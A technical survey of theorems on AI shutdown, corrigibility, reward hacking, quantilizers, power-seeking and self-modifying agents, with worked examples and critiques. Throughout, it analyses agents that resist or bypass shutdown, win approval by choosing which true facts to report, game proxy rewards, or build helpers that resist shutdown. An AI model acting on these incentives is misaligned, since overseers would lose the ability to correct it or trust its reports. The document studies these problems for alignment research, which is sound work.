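Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is *safely interruptible*, meaning that it still eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it. A small change to Sarsa makes it safely interruptible too. They also prove a version of this result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. The Q-learning result assumes that there are finitely many states, that the agent can always get back to them, and that interruptions leave it enough chances to keep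 trying every action. It describes behaviour in the limit, after temporary interruptions, and does not address permanent shutdown or successor agents. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly, can also be safely interruptible.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) gives an agent a positive reason to accept shutdown. A robot's goal is to satisfy a human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can take an action immediately and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

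Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. A rational human who knows the true value allows the action only when it is worth +10, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The general proof takes two lines. Let U be the unknown value of the action. A rational human turns it into max(U, 0), which is never less than U and never less than 0. The same must then hold for the averages:

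E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Deferring is strictly better if U could be either positive or negative. If the robot is certain of U's sign, it gains nothing by deferring, and it will bypass the human if asking lowers utility even slightly.

The inequality can fail when the human makes mistakes. Suppose the chance of +10 is 0.9, so that acting is worth 7, and the human makes the wrong choice with probability q. Deferring is then worth 0.9 × (1 − q) × 10 − 0.1 × q × 20 = 9 − 11q, so the robot bypasses anyone who errs more than about 18 percent of the time. If the chance of +10 is 0.99, the limit drops to about 2 percent, so a more confident robot tolerates less human error. Wängberg and colleagues describe the same tension in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017). *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, with an imperfectly rational human, the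 robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough.

The inequality also uses the robot's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose the action is really worth −20, but a programming error has left the robot with only two hypotheses, +5 and +10. The robot therefore believes that a rational human would never switch it off, and that it has nothing to learn from the human's decision. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) constructs cases in which errors like this remove the incentive to obey. Soares and colleagues had given an informal example of an agent that is told to maximise people's inner satisfaction and is unsure only how to do so. It would learn whether people prefer opiates or stimulants, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them.

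The off-switch theorem therefore holds only if the human rarely errs and the robot's hypotheses include the truth. An operator is most likely to need the switch when the robot's hypotheses don't include the truth.

### Thornley's three theorems

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about how agents with more ordinary preferences behave. Each theorem holds only if those preferences meet certain conditions.

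In the First Theorem, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the probability of a press. If it prefers to keep running, it reliably tries to prevent a press, because that makes its preferred outcome more likely. If it prefers shutdown, it reliably tries to cause a press. Most of the conditions are standard requirements of consistent choice, such as preferring a higher chance of a better outcome. The most debatable condition is that the agent doesn't mind the act of tampering with the button.

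The Second Theorem explains why an agent would usually have a preference about the button. It assumes *completeness*, which means that the agent either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose a research agent can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 4 in a long one, it must prefer 4 facts in a short run to 4 in a long one, because improving either option breaks an exact tie. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. At most 6 of the 36 possible pairs are ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30.

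The Third Theorem shows that a patient agent with a preference about being shut down later will make sacrifices now to satisfy it. Suppose the agent would give up one fact today for three more tomorrow, so it prefers 4 facts today and 7 tomorrow to 5 today and 4 tomorrow. If it also prefers 5 today and 4 tomorrow to 5 today followed by shutdown, it must prefer 4 today and 7 tomorrow to 5 today followed by shutdown. It will therefore give up a fact today to stay on tomorrow. If it prefers shutdown instead, by a matching argument it will give up facts to be shut down. More patient agents will give up more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

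Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting and still drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent may comply with a shutdown request because the request is evidence that carrying on would do harm, or because the agent cares about people's wishes and objects to defying them. The theorem still holds, but it no longer implies that an agent would ignore an urgent request.

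The reply works only for agents that give people's wishes enough weight. Thornley wants a shutdown button because training might fail to produce such agents. Thorstad answers that an imperfectly aligned agent is still much better aligned than one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. The theorems can't settle this disagreement because it is empirical.

### Incomplete preferences

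To be sure that an agent leaves the button alone, its designers must make it violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes violating completeness by training agents to have preferences only between *trajectories* (sequences of events up to shutdown) of the same length. Such an agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, even if one of them is slightly improved.

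Thornley argues that such an agent won't choose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown, because a competent agent never completely rules out any trajectory length. Both options are then gambles over the same set of lengths, with different odds. A sensible agent won't give anything up to change the odds between outcomes when it has no preference among them, just as a customer who likes all the ice-cream flavours equally won't bribe the seller to rig a prize wheel. Thornley proves that these conditions imply *neutrality*: the agent never gives anything up to shift the probability of shutdown from one time to another.

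Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 clip now and has a 10 percent chance of running long enough to make 2 more. If it resists, it makes none now but has a 90 percent chance of making 2 later. The expected totals are 1.2 and 1.8, so an ordinary maximiser resists. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length of time it could run. If shutdown comes early, allowing it yields 1 clip and resisting yields 0. If shutdown comes late, allowing it yields 3 and resisting yields 2. Allowing shutdown yields more clips in both cases, so the neutral agent allows it even though its goal is badly wrong.

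The theorem applies only when some way of allowing shutdown is at least as good as resisting for every length and better for at least one. Thornley expects this to hold almost always, because resisting uses up time and energy, but discusses several problems.

- *Evidence of power.* The agent may think that surviving after it resists would show how capable it is, and so expect 10 later clips instead of 2. Resisting then looks better for late shutdown, and neutrality no longer settles the choice.
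- *Managing the news.* Like the agent with the mechanical arm, a neutral agent can gain by building a robot that prevents its shutdown only after good luck. In one example, this raises its expected total, given late shutdown, from 2.5 to 3.3.
- *New agents.* It may build helpers that resist shutdown, if that happens to be an efficient way to pursue its goal.
- *Recklessness.* It will steal $2 instead of earning $1, even if theft makes shutdown almost certain and costs it a likely $100 later.

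Thornley argues that the first three will be rare or easy to notice, and that people can shut down a reckless agent and retrain it. These arguments are reasonable, but they are not part of the proof.

Thorstad objects that neutrality hurts performance. In a small grid game that lasts two steps, an agent can press a button to get three more steps and reach an extra coin. A neutral agent chooses between the two lengths at random, so it often misses that coin, and adding coins to the longer game can increase the loss without limit. Thorstad compares this to refusing to pay taxes on the grounds that one would be richer for not paying, whether or not one went to jail. Thornley replies to arguments of this kind that such reasoning is a mistake only for someone who prefers to stay out of jail, and the neutral agent has no corresponding preference for a longer run. This reply defends the agent's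 consistency but does not reduce the loss to its users.

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward scheme for training such agents. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) used it to train agents that score near the maximum for neutrality in grid games. In deployment, where every option has some chance of every length, neutrality also depends on the theorem's other conditions.

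### Nayebi's five utilities

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, rewards cooperation directly. The setting is an off-switch game in which the human and the agent each see only part of the situation and the agent can send messages. Its utility has five components:

1. *Deference*: +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
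2. *Switch access*: a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
3. *Truthfulness*: +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise.
4. *Low impact*: a penalty between 0 and −1 for changing how achievable a set of other goals is.
5. *Task*: a score between −B and B.

The agent maximises a weighted sum whose weights, α₁ to α₅, decrease in steps large enough that success at the task can't make up for a violation. If B = 1 and the smallest non-zero impact penalty is 0.1, weights of 4,000, 3,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 1 are enough.

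Theorem 1 says that the best policy in a one-round game always waits for approval, tells the truth and has no impact penalty. The proof takes any policy that sometimes acts without approval and makes it wait instead. Per unit of probability, this gains at least

2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅,

which is 2,998 with the weights above. A policy that ever skips approval is therefore not optimal. Similar swaps rule out lies and avoidable impact.

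The waiting result follows quickly from giving the agent the highest reward for waiting, and the other parts are weaker than they appear. The formula for switch access counts any state that follows the human's "off" as a shutdown state, so even a broken switch counts as working and the second component is always 0. The low-impact step assumes that some truthful message always brings the penalty to exactly 0, which may be impossible if the approved action itself uses up resources. The agent can also choose whichever of the equally low-impact true messages gets the best task score given how the human will react, so it may win approval by selecting which facts to mention.

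Theorem 2 allows for errors. If the learned utility is off by at most ε_model and the agent's policy falls short of the best one by at most ε_ctrl, the probability of a violation is at most C × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model), where C shrinks as the gaps between the weights grow. With the weights above, C is about 0.011, so keeping this bound below 1 percent requires ε_ctrl + 4ε_model to be below about 0.92, on a scale thousands of points wide.

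### Many rounds

Theorem 3 extends the result to T rounds and to agents that launch copies with the same utilities. A violation now might bring large rewards later, so the theorem requires every safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible reward per round, where γ is the discount factor. The smallest margin is less than α₄. The largest reward is taken to be α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅, which is more than 4α₄ because α₁, α₂ and α₃ are each larger than α₄. No choice of weights can therefore meet the requirement unless γ is below 1/9.

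An agent with γ = 1/9 values a reward three steps away at 1/729 of an immediate one, so the theorem covers only extremely short-sighted agents. Nayebi gives a best-case limit of 1/3 but overlooks that α₄ can't grow unless the weights above it grow too. For larger γ, Nayebi suggests limiting the size of rewards but doesn't prove that this works. Thornley's Third Theorem points to the same conflict between patience and accepting shutdown.

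The bounds are also weak where they apply. The limit on the probability of a violation grows like (1/γ)^T, so with γ = 0.05, ten rounds multiply the error by more than 500 billion. A second bound limits the chance that a "control meter", which runs from 0 (full human control) to 1, rises too far. Over ten rounds, this bound allows a 99 percent chance that the meter passes 0.5. A third bound guarantees that people end up no worse off than if they had switched the agent off at the start. It tolerates error only if the task score in every safe round exceeds B, which is impossible because B is the maximum score.

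Nayebi also considers agents that an attacker has modified. No program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Nayebi claims that a verifier can decide this efficiently for a limited number of steps by running repeated simulations, with noise added to protect private data. But the paper defines "safe" as a zero probability of violation, while the test in the proof passes any agent whose estimated probability is below 1/4. An agent with a 10 percent chance of a violation would usually pass. The proof therefore gives a way to detect large risks, but doesn't establish that a verifier can decide whether an agent is safe as the paper defines it.

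### What a trained system could meet

Developers could satisfy some of these assumptions by construction. They can fix the weights and write ordinary software that blocks unapproved actions. That software would make the agent wait for approval even without any of the five utilities, as long as the agent couldn't get around it.

The error assumption is much harder to meet. The paper's abstract mentions mean-squared error, which developers can estimate by testing, but the theorems require a limit on the largest error over every possible history. No finite set of tests can establish that limit for a trained network. Checking the limit on ε_ctrl also requires comparing the agent with the best possible policy, which is usually unknown. Nayebi suggests measuring truthfulness with question-answering benchmarks, but acknowledges that these tests work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (word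 fragments) and would need richer data for agents that work for hours.

The claim that people benefit also assumes *vigilance*, which means that the human switches the agent off whenever the proposed action looks worse than shutdown, given what the human knows. Nayebi gives an example without vigilance, in which every action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1 and the overseer approves everything. A perfectly corrigible agent then asks permission and tells the truth, but the result is worth −2 instead of the −1 from shutdown.

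## Theorems about imperfect goals and the pursuit of power

Most of the theorems so far take the agent's goal as given. But developers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they train an agent on a *proxy*, a reward function that approximates it. Some theorems describe when optimising a proxy can do harm. Others describe what agents with very different goals have in common, and provide the formal basis for the claim that most goals give an agent a reason to seek power.

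### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the value of a policy π under each reward. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

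If a proxy reward and the true reward are an unhackable pair, switching to a policy that does better on the proxy can never lower the true reward. This is easy to achieve in two uninteresting cases, when the rewards are *equivalent* (they rank all policies identically) or when one of them is *trivial* (it gives every policy the same value).

In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, and the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. The proxy and the owner's values are then an unhackable pair, because any improvement in the proxy adds at least 1 to the owner's total, and the kitchen can subtract at most 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two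 rooms but is worth less to the owner.

The previously unhackable pair of rewards becomes hackable if the robot can randomise by choosing how often to clean each room. If it starts at 50 percent for all three rooms, then raises the attic to 52 percent and cuts the kitchen to 45 percent, the attic-and-bedroom proxy rises by 0.02 but the true reward falls by 0.03.

Skalse and colleagues prove that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if they are equivalent.

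The reason is that a policy's value is linear in its visit counts, the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. The value is the dot product of the vector of visit counts and the vector of rewards. We remove from each of the two reward vectors any part that no policy can affect, scale the results to length 1, and call them u₁ and u₂. If they differ, we can start from a policy that takes every action with positive probability and move its visit counts slightly in the direction u₁ − u₂. This raises the first value by a positive multiple of 1 − u₁·u₂ and lowers the second by a positive multiple of the same quantity. The visit counts of stochastic policies fill a solid region, so a small enough step always leads to another policy. The two rewards avoid this conflict only if u₁ = u₂, in which case they rank all policies identically.

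Ruling out bad policies doesn't avoid this result, because the theorem covers any set of policies that contains a solid region, however small. Two examples are the set of all policies whose proxy value is within ε of the best, and the set of all policies that, in each state, take one action with at least 99 percent probability.

By contrast, if a set of policies is finite and at least two of them have different visit counts, every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. Gradually changing the true reward into its negative, while avoiding trivial rewards, produces such a proxy at the first point where a strict preference becomes a tie, before any preference has reversed. The deterministic policies of a finite environment form a finite set, which is why the attic-and-bedroom proxy worked at first. But this construction starts from the true reward, so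 a developer who doesn't know that reward can't use it.

A corollary in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows how small the set of policies may have to be. It proves unhackability for a set of two, a reference policy and the policy that maximises a repaired proxy. If the maximising policy scores higher than the reference policy on the repaired proxy, it is at least as good by the true reward.

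These theorems are proved, but a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but the robot is very unlikely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues concede their definition is arguably too strict, and suggest weighting pairs of policies by how likely training is to encounter them. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and that developers should limit either the policies available or the amount of optimisation.

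### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting optimisation in a way that comes with a guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates this with the example of an agent that must make money on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash.

Taylor's *quantilizer* starts from a trusted *base distribution* P, such as the trades a careful human might make and their probabilities. It ranks the trades by expected profit, keeps the best fraction q of the probability, and draws one of the remaining trades at random. With q = 0.01, a trade that survives the cut becomes 100 times as likely as before. (If a trade straddles the cut, only part of its probability survives.) The quantilizer's probability Q(a) for any action a is therefore at most P(a)/q. Multiply both sides by any non-negative cost c(a) and add up over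 all the actions:

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ P(a) · c(a).

If the base distribution has an expected cost of 10^−6, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10^−4. If a crash counts as a cost of 1, a one-in-a-million chance of a crash becomes at most one in 10,000. The chance reaches that limit if every trade that causes a crash is also among the most profitable 1 percent.

The inequality has been proved for every cost at once, so the designers don't have to specify which harms they fear. The quantilizer also has the highest expected profit of any rule that obeys the same limit on each trade's probability, because it puts as much probability on the best trades as the limit allows.

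However, the safety that the result guarantees depends on the base distribution. If the human traders have a 2 percent chance of causing a crash, the bound is 2, which is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1. If the designers use a learned imitation of the traders, and it raises the chance of a crash from 10^−6 to 10^−4, the bound rises to 1 percent. The limit also applies to good actions, so a brilliant trade that a human would find once in a million attempts comes up at most once in 10,000. In a reply to a reader, a contributor to the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

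Small risks add up over many trades, as they do with a guardrail that checks one action at a time. The limits of 10^−4 per trade sum to 1 over 10,000 separate trades. Harm that takes several steps is harder to limit. Suppose a crash requires three particular trades in a row, each harmless by itself, and a human makes each of them 1 percent of the time. The human makes all three with probability 10^−6. If each is the most profitable option at its turn, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes all three every time. In general, quantilizing n choices separately can multiply the probability of a sequence by as much as (1/q)^n. Quantilizing once, over complete three-trade plans, limits the factor to 100, but it requires a base distribution that people can trust over whole plans.

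### Why most rewards favour keeping options open

A proxy can be wrong in many ways, but many of the resulting goals may call for similar behaviour. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) develops a formal theory of this idea.

Suppose an agent can go left, to a single end state, or right, to a junction that leads to three others. It stays forever in the end state it reaches, and it cares only about its long-run average reward. If the rewards of the four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so going right is optimal three times in four, whatever the distribution. An agent that cared only about its next reward would compare the left end state with the junction. If the junction's reward were drawn in the same way, that agent would go right half the time.

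Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state s as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there, across a range of reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the highest value the agent can achieve from s. Subtracting R(s), the reward for already being in s, leaves only the value the agent can still influence. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the left end state has a power of 0.5 and the junction has a power of 0.75.

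The formal result holds even if the rewards aren't independent. It is about a reward function's *orbit*, the set of all reward functions made by shuffling its values among the states. For example, the values 10, 5, 3 and 0 can be arranged on the four end states in 24 ways. Going left is best in 6 of them and going right is best in 18.

For agents that maximise average reward, the theorem compares two sets of long-run behaviours, such as staying in one state or going round a loop. Suppose the larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller, and neither shares states with any other behaviour that could be uniquely optimal. Then in every orbit, at least as many rewards favour the larger set as the smaller. The proof starts with any reward that favours the smaller set and swaps the values of that set's states with those of their copies. The new reward favours the larger set, and different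 starting rewards give different new ones, so at least as many rewards favour the larger set. A related theorem holds at any discount rate, but it needs symmetries that the paper describes as hard to satisfy.

Turner and colleagues proved these theorems. Models usually represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions. But optimal policies do not always seek power, and the paper includes an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. The paper also conjectures that optimal policies for far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

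### Agents that aren't optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, which applies to any decision procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is *retargetable* n times over from outcomes A to outcomes B if there are n ways of shuffling the setting that each turn a preference for A into a preference for B, with no two results alike. Turner and Tadepalli prove that every orbit, meaning all the settings that can be reached by shuffling a given one, then contains at least n settings that favour B for each one that favours A.

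In the four-state example, the left end state's reward can be swapped with each of the other three, so n = 3. Ignoring ties, at least three quarters of every orbit therefore favours going right, whereas the earlier theorem guaranteed only half.

The condition covers any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of outcomes, including a quantilizer whose base distribution treats all outcomes alike. But if the base distribution gives shutdown a probability of 99.9 percent and q is 0.01, the quantilizer shuts down at least 90 percent of the time whatever its utility function, so changing that function cannot retarget it. A suitable base distribution can therefore remove the tendency.

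An agent must also be competent enough to be retargeted. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, players collect items in a series of rooms. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too little to leave the first room, whatever the items are worth. An algorithm that could explore three more rooms would get the sword there if it were worth more than the key in the first room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate, without proof, that better training methods are generally more retargetable, which would make the tendency to seek power grow with capability.

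### Most rewards and the goals that training produces

These theorems count reward functions but don't account for how likely developers are to choose each one, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. If, 99 times in 100, developers choose a reward that favours shutdown, an optimal agent will accept shutdown 99 times in 100, even though three quarters of the orbit favours avoiding it. Turner and Tadepalli also note that reward adjusts a network during training but doesn't ensure that the network will try to maximise reward in new situations.

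Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that shuffled goals therefore tell us little about actual agents. For example, a person might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Half of the ways to assign those two values to the two acts favour robbery. Adding blackmail and murder as options raises the share that favours a crime to three quarters, but it does not make this person more likely to commit one.

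The count also depends on how a model divides the world into states. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states in which the agent can stay and count sheep, and the other branch still has three, then about 97 percent of the arrangements of rewards favour Dreamland. Anyone who accepts the counting argument must therefore accept that Dreamland would neutralise most agents. One could reply that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, but this abandons the assumption that rewards are equally likely in any arrangement, which the shutdown argument also needs. The objection does not refute the theorems, but it is a good reason not to infer probabilities from a diagram of states.

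Thorstad also points out that an agent can avoid shutdown, or want more power in the theorems' sense, without wanting to disempower humanity. An agent that wants to save the whales seeks power in this sense by getting into a better position to save them. Thorstad cites Gallow's argument that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

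Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it refused. Thorstad offers this as evidence that training can produce better goals than a random shuffle, but the evidence is weak because a model can describe the right conduct in a conversation and still behave differently as an agent.

In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Turner called objective maximisation "an unnatural or improper frame" for alignment, partly because of the power-seeking theorems. Turner and Tadepalli state that their results don't prove that people will build unaligned agents that seek power. Turner has since doubted that research on power-seeking would be essential to solving alignment.

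### How far power can be ranked

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the original idea with theorems that don't assume discounted rewards. In these theorems, an agent moves through a finite decision tree and maximises the expected utility of the final outcome. Its utility function is drawn at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike and doesn't rule out any region of possible utility functions, and the agent almost surely cares about something. One position gives more power than another if it offers a wider range of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes.

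Tarsney proves that if one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position also leaves room to adjust each of the other's lotteries in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Survival roughly fits the first condition, because a surviving agent can usually do nothing and get the same lottery as if it had been destroyed. But most real choices close off some lotteries while opening others.

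Turner's theorems relabel outcomes, which makes more positions comparable, but Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of power can predict what agents with random goals choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. Option 1 lets the agent eliminate one of them and makes the other three equally likely. Option 2 lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that assigns utility 0 to one outcome and 1 to the rest gets an expected utility of 1 from option 1 and 5/6 from option 2. An agent that assigns utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest gets 1/3 from option 1 and 1/2 from option 2. Which option is more popular depends on which kind of agent is more common, and the assumptions about random goals don't determine that.

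The prediction is stronger for agents that could gain *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No utility function ranks any other position above it, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Suppose absolute power is worth 1 to an agent and a failed attempt to gain it is worth 0. The agent will accept up to an 80 percent chance of failure if its other prospects are worth 0.2, but only up to 10 percent if they are worth 0.9.

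Tarsney doesn't argue that real agents' goals are anything like random. One agent's power doesn't always come at the expense of others. In Tarsney's example, several friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept anyone else's choice of toppings, so each has absolute power over the order. When agents want different things and refuse to defer, one agent's power must come at least partly at the expense of others. Exactly when a power-seeking agent will also have reason to disempower others remains an open question.

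## Proofs about agents that modify themselves or build successors

Most of the theorems so far assume that an agent keeps running the program it started with. An agent that can edit its own code, or write a successor, might remove the property that a theorem guarantees. Researchers have therefore looked for agents that approve a change only when it is an improvement by the agent's own standards. The earliest detailed proposal requires the agent to prove this before every change.

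### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and a list of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the program's initial code, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function that accounts for computing time.

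1. The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. Shorter programs get more time.
2. A proof-writing program can also propose a rewrite, called a *switchprog*.
3. The searcher checks whether the latest line of the proof is a *target theorem*, which states that switching to the switchprog at a given time has higher expected utility than continuing with the present program.
4. If it is, and there is still time, the machine hands control to the switchprog, which may overwrite everything, including the searcher.

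Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that, if the axioms are consistent, starting any rewrite chosen in this way has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another one. This follows because the option of continuing with the present program includes every rewrite that the searcher would find later, so the target theorem already compares the chosen rewrite with all of them.

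Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 per step. Rewrite A would earn 2 per step but delete the searcher. If the searcher would take another 100 steps to find rewrite B, which earns 3 per step, waiting is worth 100 + 2,700 = 2,800 and A is worth 2,000. The target theorem for A is false, so the machine should wait. If B would take 900 steps to find, waiting is worth 900 + 300 = 1,200. Rewrite A then counts as globally optimal even though B is the better program, because the optimum depends on what the current searcher would find and when.

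The theorem also guarantees real improvements only if the axioms are true, and consistency is not enough. Suppose the axioms include the claim that button 3 always pays, but on the real panel only button 5 pays. These axioms are consistent, and the machine can use them to prove that it should rewrite itself to press button 3 forever.

The machine must also ignore any change that it can't prove is an improvement, and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem there may be many such improvements. Schmidhuber notes that in some environments the machine can never prove a target theorem. It then runs its initial program forever, and the optimality theorem guarantees nothing because it applies only to rewrites. Other improvements, such as doubling the speed of a subroutine, may be easy to prove.

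A second theorem shows that the search takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest suitable proof-writing program would take by itself. If that program has 20 instructions, each chosen from 32 possibilities, the factor is around 10^30.

### Löb's theorem

The benefit of rewriting the proof searcher depends on the rewrites that the new searcher will later approve, so the machine may have to prove that whatever the new searcher proves is true. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 limits the machine's ability to prove this.

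Let T be a theory that includes basic arithmetic, and write □P for "T proves P". By Löb's theorem, if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. So unless T can already prove P, it cannot prove that a proof of P in T would be reliable.

The argument uses three standard facts about provability:

- If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- T proves □A → □□A.

It also uses a self-referential sentence L, built by Gödel's method, that T proves equivalent to □L → P. Informally, L means "if T proves this sentence, then P". Now suppose that T proves □P → P. Then T also proves each of these lines:

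1. L → (□L → P), which is half of the equivalence.
2. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 1 and the first two facts.
3. □L → □P, from line 2 and the third fact.
4. □L → P, from line 3 and the assumption.
5. L, from line 4 and the other half of the equivalence.
6. □L, from line 5 and the first fact.
7. P, from lines 4 and 6.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which P is "0 = 1".

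### The Löbian obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. It calls such agents *tiling* because the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to the most straightforward way of formalising this.

Suppose a controller runs a chemical plant and takes an action only if a formal theory T proves that the action is safe. It is considering handing over to a faster controller that follows the same rule with the same theory. It can't list everything the faster controller will do, since working that out would take as long as doing the job. But it can prove that the successor will take an action b only if T proves that b is safe, written □(b is safe).

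To approve the successor, the controller must infer "b is safe" from □(b is safe). By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication for a particular action only if T already proves that the action is safe. The controller would therefore have to check the successor's possible actions itself, which defeats the purpose of building the successor. Adding the principle "whatever T proves is true" to T doesn't help, because the principle would have to cover the enlarged theory's own proofs, and the theory would then prove 0 = 1.

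One way around this is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₁ be T plus the principle that T's proofs are reliable, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can trust a successor that uses T₉. But each generation can prove less than its parent, and after ten generations the agents can no longer approve a successor in this way. Fallenstein's *parametric polymorphism* only partially solves this problem, by letting agents reason about an unspecified number of levels so that the number doesn't visibly decrease.

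Another approach is for agents to reason with probabilities instead of proofs. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong did not prove that any agent reasoning this way would trust its successors. Christiano and colleagues proposed a logic that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, but it is computationally infeasible.

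An agent can also trust its successor too much. Suppose its goal is that somebody eventually presses a button. If it can prove that its successor will ensure this, it may leave the job to the successor, which can reason the same way about the next one. If every agent does this, nobody ever presses the button. This is the *procrastination paradox*, and both Christiano's logic and agents that use reflective oracles fail in its usual set-up.

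### Logical induction

An agent that trusts its successors only with some probability needs a way to be uncertain about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from any true statement, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats mathematical beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the share's price is the probability the reasoner assigns to the statement. A slow process publishes proved theorems day by day. Traders buy and sell at the current prices, using any strategy that a polynomial-time program can generate.

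A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Which losses and gains count as possible depends on the theorems published so far. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

For example, suppose the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stays at 50 cents for every n. A trader who sells one share in each statement receives 50 cents and pays out 10 cents on average, for a profit of about $400 on 1,000 shares. A trader can't keep profiting this way against a logical inductor, so the price must approach 10 cents as n grows, provided no efficient program can predict the digits.

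Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable algorithm meets the criterion. The algorithm combines all the traders into one, with a budget for each, and sets prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing that day. Such prices exist by a fixed-point theorem, which applies because a trader's orders must change continuously as prices change.

Many other properties follow from the criterion:

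- The prices converge, and the limits obey the laws of probability. If one statement implies another, its limiting price is no higher.
- When an efficient program can list a series of provable statements, the inductor learns to price them near $1, often long before anybody could prove them one by one.
- The inductor learns what its own current prices are without contradicting itself. For the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents", the price approaches 50 cents as the days go by.
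- It learns to trust its future prices more than its present ones. Roughly, if it assumes that a later price will be above 90 cents, its present price under that assumption is at least about 90 cents.

This self-trust doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because it is approximate and the inductor never has to prove that all its future conclusions are true.

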